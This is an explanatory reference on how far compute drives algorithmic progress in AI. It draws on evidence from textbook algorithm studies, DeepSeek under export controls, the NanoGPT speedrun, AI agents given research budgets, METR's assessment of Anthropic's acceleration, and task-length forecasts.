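| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year | Unclear, since computing power rose 10,000-fold |
| Mixed integer programming (optimisation with some whole-number choices) | Speed doubled each year | All of it, since the hardware was fixed |
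| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

Researchers can isolate the effect of hardware by running the same program with different amounts of computing power. A typical Go program had about a 65% chance of beating a copy of itself with half the computing power, and further doublings helped less. Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware in many of these fields.

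Hanson considered several common causes and thought hardware the most plausible. On this view, people always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore on slow computers. Hanson later added that people might also know of algorithms that work better only on larger machines. In either case, algorithmic progress should slow when hardware progress does.

### How real is the coincidence?

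The rates in the table differ more than the summary suggests. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, then on a logarithmic scale satisfiability solvers improved between a seventh and two fifths as fast as hardware, and mixed integer programming improved twice as fast as hardware.

Grace also warned that people tend to write reports about algorithms that have improved a lot. The physics figures, for example, came from a document that argued for funding large simulations. Competitions announced in advance are less prone to this bias, and the satisfiability competitions showed much slower progress than retrospective surveys of the same field.

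Progress in one type of linear programming fit Hanson's pattern very well until 2004, but not afterward. By then, algorithms had become 3,300 times faster and hardware 1,600 times faster. The algorithms then improved little until 2011.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, avoided much of the selection problem by starting from 57 textbooks. They found 113 families of algorithms, each for solving one problem, such as sorting a list. They then searched more than 1,137 papers for improvements, meaning algorithms whose worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem than before.

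About half of the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone had found a way to avoid an exponential number of steps. In the rest, the amount of improvement depended heavily on the size of the problem.

| Items in the problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
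| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

Algorithm families have improved at rates that differ by many orders of magnitude. If hardware set the pace for algorithms in general, most families should have improved at roughly the hardware rate. The share of known families that researchers improved was also higher in the 1970s, at 34%, than in later decades, even though computers kept getting much faster. Some algorithms had probably reached their theoretical limit by then, and researchers may also have moved on to approximate methods.

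This is good evidence against a general law, but weaker evidence about AI. Sherry and Thompson counted only exact algorithms, and a mathematician can often prove on paper that such an algorithm takes fewer steps. Machine-learning researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a method works, so they have more use for fast computers. A chess engine or a language model also combines many techniques, whose stalls and breakthroughs partly cancel out. That may be why whole applications improve more steadily than single algorithms.

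### Three ways compute could help

The most obvious way more compute can lead to better algorithms is through experiments. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that researchers with more compute can run more tests of their ideas. They can also run larger tests, which matters if a method behaves differently in a large model.

More compute can also make old ideas useful. Suppose that one method takes *n*² steps to solve a problem with *n* items, and another takes 1,000*n*. The second method is ten times slower with 100 items, but a thousand times faster with a million. As researchers get larger computers and use them to solve larger problems, they will adopt methods like the second one after another, and their algorithms will seem to improve even if all the ideas are decades old.

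Sherry and Thompson mention a 1990 method for multiplying matrices that needs fewer steps in theory, but has such a large fixed overhead that they knew of no one who had implemented it or its successors. Other methods bring larger gains as problems grow. For finding the nearest match in a dataset, the total gain from better algorithms is 15-fold for 100 items and about 4 million-fold for 100 million items.

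Compute affects which methods researchers look for. A lab that expects to train with 10²⁶ FLOP has little reason to spend a year on a method that helps only below 10²⁰ FLOP.

Efficiency would rise with compute in all three cases, but the cases differ in what happens when a developer's compute stops growing. If progress depends on experiments, the developer can still run as many as before, though it may learn less from each as the easy ideas run out. If progress comes from old ideas that become practical with more compute, it stops once the developer has adopted all the ideas that work at its current scale. If compute mainly affects which methods researchers look for, they can turn to different methods that suit the compute they have, and efficiency may keep rising.

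### Do researchers look for methods that use what is plentiful?

The British economist John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when an input becomes relatively expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. By that reasoning, cheap compute should shift researchers' interest from saving compute to saving whatever remains scarce, such as skilled labour.

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) showed that a *market size effect* works against the *price effect* that Hicks had in mind. Under the price effect, goods that rely on a scarce input sell for more, so inventions that help produce them earn more. The market size effect favours the abundant input, because an invention that works with it has more potential users. For example, a better chip design is worth more when there are ten million chips than when there are ten thousand.

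The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily producers can replace one input with the other. In lecture notes for an MIT course, Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, derives a formula for two inputs. The notes use skilled and unskilled workers, but the formula would be the same for compute (*C*) and labour (*L*). If *N*<sub>C</sub> and *N*<sub>L</sub> measure how far inventions have raised the productivity of each, then in the long run

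$$\frac{N_C}{N_L} \propto \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{\sigma-1}$$

When σ is above 1, abundant compute attracts inventions that make compute more productive. When σ is below 1, it attracts inventions that make labour more productive. The table shows what happens if compute per worker rises tenfold.

| σ | Productivity of compute relative to labour | Value of a unit of compute relative to labour, before methods change | The same value after methods change |
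|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32× | 0.01× | 0.03× |
| 1 | unchanged | 0.1× | 0.1× |
| 2 | 10× | 0.32× | unchanged |
| 3 | 100× | 0.46× | 10× |

Even with σ at 0.5, new methods raise the relative value of compute about threefold, because more productive workers can use more compute. With σ above 2, compute becomes more valuable relative to labour than when it was scarce. Developers would then want to buy still more, so the supply claim would reinforce the demand claim.

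Acemoglu uses the theory to explain why machines often replaced skilled artisans in the early nineteenth century, when unskilled workers were becoming more numerous, and why many twentieth-century technologies favoured educated workers, whose numbers were growing. Most estimates of σ between skilled and unskilled workers are between 1.4 and 2. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the inputs to AI models.

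An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies similar reasoning to the finding that the main gains in language models have depended on scale. It describes a hypothetical world in which researchers know exactly which designs would lead to superintelligence but lack the compute to use them. We don't seem to live in that world. The appendix suggests this is because researchers with little compute have no incentive to look for such designs and couldn't check whether the designs worked.

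If this is right, methods suit large training runs partly because researchers expected to have them. Researchers facing a lasting limit on compute might find methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Future progress would then depend less on growing compute than the scale dependence measured so far suggests.

The argument is plausible, but it's hard to test because nobody has a record of the methods that researchers chose not to look for. The analogy to Acemoglu's model is also loose, because inventors in that model hold permanent patents and sell to everyone, whereas AI labs often keep their methods secret and use them only in their own models. A lab still gains more from a method that improves its largest training run, so the incentive should be in the same direction as in Acemoglu's model.

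### How much compute did past innovations need?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about DeepSeek) measured the compute behind 36 pretraining innovations, each used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute for all the models trained in the paper that introduced it. He also estimated the speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips but only for a short time.

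Training the original transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run uses 2.5 million times as much compute. In MIT estimates of how efficiency gains depend on scale, switching to the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The most valuable idea of the period therefore took little compute to test, and most of its value came later, when developers could train much larger models with it.

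Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these were faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers didn't need to train a whole model to check that the results were as good. They still needed hardware, though. For example, ZeRO, which helps spread training over many chips, used chips with about as much combined speed as 50 Nvidia H100s.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a limit on compute. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that such limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

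That conclusion depends on how important the missing half was, and Barnett counts every innovation equally. The published experiments also account for only part of the compute used. Researchers rarely report their failures, and developers may have used far more compute to confirm that a method works in a large model. On the other hand, researchers may have needed less compute than they used, since with less available they could have run smaller tests and abandoned bad ideas sooner.

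Compute use grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38) among innovations that used more than a negligible amount. The price-performance of chips improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money. This growth may mean that new ideas are getting harder to test, but it could equally mean that researchers use whatever compute they have.

The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so published experiments have fallen further behind them. At those rates, the gap widens about 30-fold in five years. This is some evidence against the idea that researchers can only make progress with experiments close in size to the largest training runs, though Barnett had no data on the secret experiments of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If the trend continues to 2028, the typical innovation that uses more than a negligible amount of compute will take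 about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the typical hardware will be about 1,000 H100s.

### Can researchers replace experiments with thought?

A lab short of compute could hire more researchers, who might design better experiments or predict which ideas will fail. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well this works by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

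Their method relies on prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labs can easily replace labour with compute, they should respond by using much more compute per researcher. If *K* is experiment compute, *H* the number of staff, *w* the wage and *r* the price of compute, then a lab that minimises its costs will choose

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

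Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 observations, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that compute and labour are good substitutes.

They then measured compute as the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, calculated by dividing experiment compute by training compute. They did this because an experiment that was close to the frontier in 2018 would be tiny by 2024 standards. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

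| Data and method | σ with compute in FLOP | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The results differ because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labs spent a growing share of their research money on compute. This looks like a switch to a cheaper input if compute is measured in FLOP, but like an inability to do without an increasingly expensive input if it is measured in large experiments.

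Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check. That overstates the similarity for the FLOP version, since one of its estimates, 0.89, is on the other side of 1.

The near-frontier version has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. The estimate of σ then depends only on how the number of staff varied with relative prices among observations with the same training compute, and contains no independent information about experiments. In the FLOP version, the assumption does no harm if the true ratio was constant, even if it wasn't a third, but it would bias the estimate if the ratio changed over time.

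The elasticity also determines how much extra compute helps without extra staff. Suppose labour and compute have equal weight in research, and a lab gets 100 times as much compute with the same staff. If σ is 2.58, its effective research effort rises about 35-fold. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and if σ is zero, it doesn't rise at all. People usually cite strong complementarity to argue that compute is important, but it also means that a lab can't speed up progress much by adding only chips.

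Whitfill and Wu later helped to write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive. It also describes a METR experiment that gives more direct evidence on spending. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, the small model used in the speedrun contest, and counted the cost of both running the agents and testing their ideas. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. More compute led to better methods, but with sharply diminishing returns. The curve of progress against spending comes from a single run on a model that people had already optimised heavily, so returns could be better with stronger agents or on problems that have received less work.

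Comparisons between academic researchers are less informative. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, reviewed 6,517 papers and found that those with more compute tended to be cited more. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion about leading conference papers on language processing. Citations don't measure efficiency gains, and a well-funded group may attract more attention for reasons unrelated to its compute.

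### Why equal growth rates don't settle the question

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research inputs. Based on the 2024 study of pretraining, it assumes that efficiency triples each year. Staff numbers at leading labs have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so the paper assumes that labour and experiment compute also triple each year. The ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is then ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

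This is a modern version of Hanson's coincidence. If we replace experiment compute with total research effort in the research equation from the start of this reference, the steady growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort equals λ/β. If this ratio were 1, doubling research effort would eventually double efficiency.

But the calculation assumes that research effort causes the gains, so it can't be evidence for that claim. The ratio could still be 1 if better methods had brought in the money for more researchers and chips, or if existing methods had become more efficient at larger scale. The task-length forecasts by Whitfill and colleagues make the same assumption without testing it.

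Even if research effort causes the gains, the ratio doesn't show how much compute contributed. Labour and compute grew at about the same rate, so the calculation gives 1 whether the gains came from researchers, experiments or any mixture of the two. To separate their contributions, the paper would use each input's share of spending, assuming that labs spend their money where it helps most. Those shares reflect how valuable labs believe experiments are, and the labs could be wrong.

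The match between efficiency and research inputs may not be real either. The ratio would be 0.4 if efficiency grew only 1.6-fold a year, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, and 2.1 if it grew tenfold, the best guess of Epoch AI's Ho. The research inputs are just as uncertain, because the compute that leading labs use for research may not grow at the same rate as the world's stock of chips. For example, Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use grew about sevenfold in the year to mid-2026 if costs fell by 30%. The way labs do research is also changing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so an estimate that assumes steady growth may already be out of date.

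A lab could get much better evidence by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes this experiment, and notes that it would be expensive with human researchers but cheaper with AI agents. The cheapest option it suggests is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or twice both. Their answers would only be opinions, but they would separate the effects of labour and compute, which have grown together in nearly all the historical data.

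## What happens to algorithmic progress when compute is scarce?

No lab has published an experiment that randomly varied how much compute its teams got. The closest substitutes are cases where something outside the researchers' control limited their compute, or where progress sped up but growth in training compute did not.

### Chinese developers under export controls

In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. A year later the United States barred the H800 too, but DeepSeek already had some and trained V3 on 2,048 of them.

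Several of the savings described in DeepSeek's V3 technical report look like responses to the H800's slow links. DeepSeek scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data travelled between them, and it sent each token to parts of the network on at most four machines. It also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. These methods get more operations out of each hour of chip time but barely change the number of operations, so they don't count as algorithmic efficiency.

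V3's mixture-of-experts design produced the largest saving in FLOP. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, took more than ten times as many. But Google researchers, who had plenty of chips, were developing mixture-of-experts models years before the export controls. Hicks's idea that people invent ways to save what is scarce therefore explains DeepSeek's handling of the slow links better than it explains most of the saving in FLOP.

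Scarcity doesn't seem to have made DeepSeek improve unusually fast, either. By Amodei's estimate, V3's cost was in line with the existing trend.

DeepSeek also had more chips than the 2,048 used for V3. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. DeepSeek later wrote that it had used A100s for trials on a smaller model before it trained R1. In his essay, Amodei mentions a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including versions made for the Chinese market, and guesses that large American developers had only two or three times as many. The often-quoted $5.6 million cost of V3 leaves out the earlier research and experiments.

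Some of DeepSeek's efficiency may have come from other companies' compute. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek answered that V3's training text included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not added such answers deliberately. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed only about 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek. Even at 5,000 tokens each, they would total less than a billion tokens, which is tiny compared with V3's training text. But a small set of well-chosen examples can help a lot in post-training, and nobody outside these companies can say how much of their efficiency came from training on other models' outputs.

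DeepSeek says that it needs more compute. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the chip bans were a problem for the company but that money had never been one. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign labs to get the same result, with a factor of two coming from weaker model designs and training methods and another factor of two from less efficient use of data. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that the company planned to use more.

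Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American labs could devote huge amounts of compute to research on their next models, while serving customers used up most of his team's compute. Developers have an obvious interest in blaming a lack of chips for their position, but it is hard to see why DeepSeek would plan larger training runs if better methods could easily replace the extra compute.

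The export controls are still a poor natural experiment. Nvidia sold China a weaker chip, the H20, for most of 2024 and 2025, and in December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales of the stronger H200. Chinese developers could also read American papers and study American models, so imitation could have hidden much of any slowdown in their own discoveries. DeepSeek's progress shows that a lab with fewer chips can follow closely behind the leaders, but not how quickly the leaders would advance if they all had fewer chips.

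### A contest on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun is a cleaner case, because competitors must set every record on the same hardware, eight H100s. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the record up to autumn 2025. The latest time in the table comes from a post listed on Backlist (2026) about how an AI system from the developer Recursive cut the record by more than two seconds.

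| Date | Record time | Speed-up since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1× |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15× |
| July 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15× |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19× |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 32× |
| June 2026 | 77 seconds | 35× |

The record fell 15-fold in the first eight months. Over the next 17 months it improved at a rate of about 1.8-fold a year.

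The early gains were fast because competitors were catching up with published research. METR sorted the first 77 records by the source of their ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, and techniques competitors adapted from earlier work added another factor of 3. Ideas invented for the contest added a factor of only 1.6, about 14% of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale. So most of the gain on fixed hardware came from ideas other people had developed, sometimes with far more compute.

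Original ideas became more common after January 2025, and progress continued. METR estimated that each 1% speed-up since then has taken about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. That cost stayed about the same as the record time halved, even though one might expect ideas to get harder to find. The estimate is rough, since it relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses about the effort behind each record.

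The two contributors had set about 25 records between them, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips. One of them said they were short of ideas, not compute. This is the best evidence against a strict version of the supply claim, that progress needs ever more experiment compute.

However, the contest has an advantage over a leading lab because its efficiency gains make full-size trials cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour, a full training run cost $12 when the record was 45 minutes and costs about 34 cents at 77 seconds, so a contributor with a fixed budget can run 35 times as many full-size trials as before. A leading lab usually uses its efficiency gains to train a larger model, so its full-size trials don't get cheaper in the same way. The contest's experiment compute may have stayed nearly constant in FLOP, but it came to allow many more full-size trials.

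Some of the ideas also work at much larger scale. One competitor invented the Muon optimiser for the contest, and Chinese developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which have thousands of times as many parameters as the contest's model. Researchers can therefore make some discoveries that matter for leading models using little compute. Muon may be exceptional, though, because many of the later speed-ups are adjustments to that one small model.

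### Giving AI agents a budget

If ideas are the constraint, AI agents might help by supplying more of them. In July 2026 METR tested this on the speedrun using a measure called the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

METR started six models from the March 2026 record and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and experiments. The models had 32 H100s to test their ideas. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster.

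If each 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human work, the expenditure horizon is $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost. At $1,000 per 1%, both horizons fall below $200, and at $10,000 they rise to $14,400 and $9,400.

Each further gain by the newer models cost much more than the last, and most of their ideas were minor adjustments to settings. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas were good enough to adopt, but these accounted for only 50% to 60% of the speed-up. Experiments made up roughly 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's setup encouraged agents to run many. Extra compute therefore did little to help an agent that had run out of good ideas.

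In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents used even more compute, about 14,000 H200 hours over roughly 10,000 runs, on a separate version of the contest. Competitors in this version try to reduce the number of training steps and may change little except the optimiser. The agents cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

Stronger models have since done better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models by how much of the gap they closed between a starting recipe and the human record. Opus 4.8 closed 39%, Moonshot's Kimi K3 closed 52%, and Claude Fable 5 closed 82%, after almost nine days of work. So the point at which extra experiments stop helping depends on how good the researcher is, and METR's dollar figures apply only to the agents of mid-2026. Still, the percentages imply a human record of about 2,600 steps, which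 means people had beaten the agents' May record by a much wider margin than the agents had when they set it.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Anthropic isn't short of compute by ordinary standards, but growth in training compute doesn't explain the recent speedup in its progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside review of how a leading lab does its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment.

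METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate relies partly on unreleased Anthropic models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given an estimate of 1.7 times, which didn't include the newest of these models.

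The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The index consists of tasks with easily checked answers, and progress on other work may be slower. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

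METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant to human researchers. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers those answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a faster researcher doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

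Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other developers. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should, and that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

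The finding about training compute leaves open whether experiment compute or inference compute sped up Anthropic's research. METR saw data on how much Anthropic spends running AI agents, but the public version gives no figures separating the agents' contribution from that of extra experiments. METR found no sign that a shortage of experiment compute would hold back progress in the next 12 months. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, and METR says its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

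Anthropic's accounts give a partial answer. Its total compute spending grew about as fast in the year to mid-2026 as it had since 2023, but spending on training, research and internal use grew faster than the total that year. Anthropic therefore moved a larger share of its compute into R&D.

Tadepalli argues that this compute accounts for much of the progress METR attributes to AI. He uses a formula in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and R&D compute has an exponent of 0.45. If AI doubles research labour and Anthropic doubles its R&D compute to match, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the 80% METR attributes to AI by 55% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

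Whether the extra compute is a separate cause depends partly on definition, since Anthropic may have used more of it because AI made experiments more valuable. But the distinction matters if compute becomes scarce. Under the formula, if AI doubles research labour while R&D compute stays fixed, progress speeds up only 1.46-fold. Tadepalli therefore thinks his argument favours regulations that restrict R&D compute. Anthropic has published no data that would test the formula's exponents.

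### How much would slower compute growth delay progress?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast of task length starts from the assumption that compute drives algorithmic progress. Let *Y* be the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, *T* training compute and *A* algorithmic efficiency. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that *Y* follows a power law in effective compute, so that

$$Y \propto (AT)^{\gamma}$$

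where γ is a constant. If *g* stands for the growth rate of each quantity on a logarithmic scale, then

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_T + g_A)$$

In the research equation from the beginning of this reference, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute both grow at the rate *g*, then

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of task length.

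Whitfill and colleagues tested the first step with Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. The models in each family use the same methods at different sizes, so their results show how task length changes with compute alone. A single value of γ fitted both families well, explaining 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after adjusting for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. But the test doesn't measure the second step, from experiment compute to better methods, because the methods in each family stay the same.

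The forecast delay for month-long tasks, from 2029 to 2033, is for agents that succeed half the time. It assumes that OpenAI's compute keeps growing after 2030 at its projected 2029–2030 rate. Agents that succeed 80% of the time are forecast to arrive seven years later than the old trend suggests. This delay is longer because agents reach 80% reliability on tasks of any given length later than they reach 50%, so more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows.

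This example compares the model with one in which efficiency grows independently of compute. Suppose training compute has been growing fivefold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate, while task length has doubled every seven months. Those rates imply a γ of about 0.42. Suppose growth in all compute then halves on a logarithmic scale, from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year. The table shows how long task length takes to double seven times in each model, from about an hour and 20 minutes to a working month of 167 hours.

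| What drives efficiency | Efficiency growth per year | Doubling time of task length | Time for seven doublings | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown in compute | 3.5× | 7 months | 4.1 years | none |
| Efficiency grows on its own | 3.5× | 9.7 months | 5.7 years | 1.6 years |
| Labour and experiment compute | 2.6× | 11.3 months | 6.6 years | 2.5 years |
| Experiment compute alone | 1.9× | 14 months | 8.2 years | 4.1 years |

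Slower growth in training compute alone causes a 1.6-year delay. The effect of compute on discovery adds another 2.5 years if experiments are the only input to research. The third row uses Tadepalli's weights and assumes that research labour grew as fast as compute before the slowdown and keeps growing at that rate.

Efficiency growth would fall to its new rate gradually. If β is 1, nearly two thirds of the fall happens in the first year, and accounting for this gradual fall shortens the longest delay by about six months. The model also leaves out the time developers need to turn new compute into better methods and finished models.

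### What Anthropic's speed-up means for these forecasts

In the model with experiment compute alone, capabilities can improve faster only if compute grows faster. Ho and colleagues assume that capability scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute. If so, and if Anthropic started from the growth rates in the example, efficiency would have to grow about 46-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold for progress to become 1.9 times as fast with training compute still growing fivefold a year. Experiment compute would have to grow roughly 140-fold a year to cause that efficiency growth on its own.

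Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use grew only about sevenfold in the year to mid-2026. Under the compute-only model, even a 1.3-fold speed-up would require experiment compute to grow 15-fold a year. Sevenfold growth would be enough only if the speed-up were 1.1-fold, the lowest of METR's alternative estimates. The required growth depends heavily on the starting rates, but if efficiency had already been growing tenfold a year, a 1.9-fold speed-up would still need experiment compute to grow nearly 60-fold. METR's finding is therefore strong evidence that the compute-only model does not describe Anthropic in 2026, unless the index greatly exaggerates the speed-up.

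The finding also doesn't support a model in which efficiency grows at a fixed rate on its own, because extending the old efficiency trend would have missed the speed-up. Both models start from an old rate of progress. If growth in task length at Anthropic has sped up as much as the index, task length now doubles in less than four months, and the dates in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast are too late even before accounting for any slowdown.

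The model with research labour fits better because AI assistance can make the labour input grow much faster than staff numbers. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their main forecast rules this out. In an appendix, they add labour to the research equation and get the original result again if labour growth slows along with compute growth.

That condition is more likely to hold when AI supplies the labour, because AI agents run on chips. A developer that couldn't get more chips would have to divide those it had among agents, experiments, training and customers. The third row of the table may therefore be too optimistic for a lab that depends on AI agents. But more efficient models let the same chips run more or better agents, so AI labour could keep growing for some time after the chip supply stopped growing.

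Such a lab could speed up indefinitely only if this feedback is strong enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one that continues without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In its basic model, efficiency gains affect the pace of discovery by changing how hard the next improvement is to find and by making AI systems better able to contribute to research. Growth in efficiency speeds up only if the pace of discovery rises by more than 1% for each 1% gain in efficiency.

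The paper estimates that AI assistance could keep progress from slowing during a compute shortage only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Its rough estimate of the actual figure, based on engineers' reports since the arrival of coding agents, is 9%. If that is right, AI assistance would soften the effect of a shortage but not prevent a slowdown. The estimate dates from September 2026, before METR's review, and the paper notes that the figure has been rising.

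Anthropic's speed-up can't show whether the feedback has passed the threshold, because the company's R&D compute was growing about sevenfold a year at the time. A better test would be a period in which a lab's agents kept improving while its total compute stayed flat, but no leading developer has reported one.
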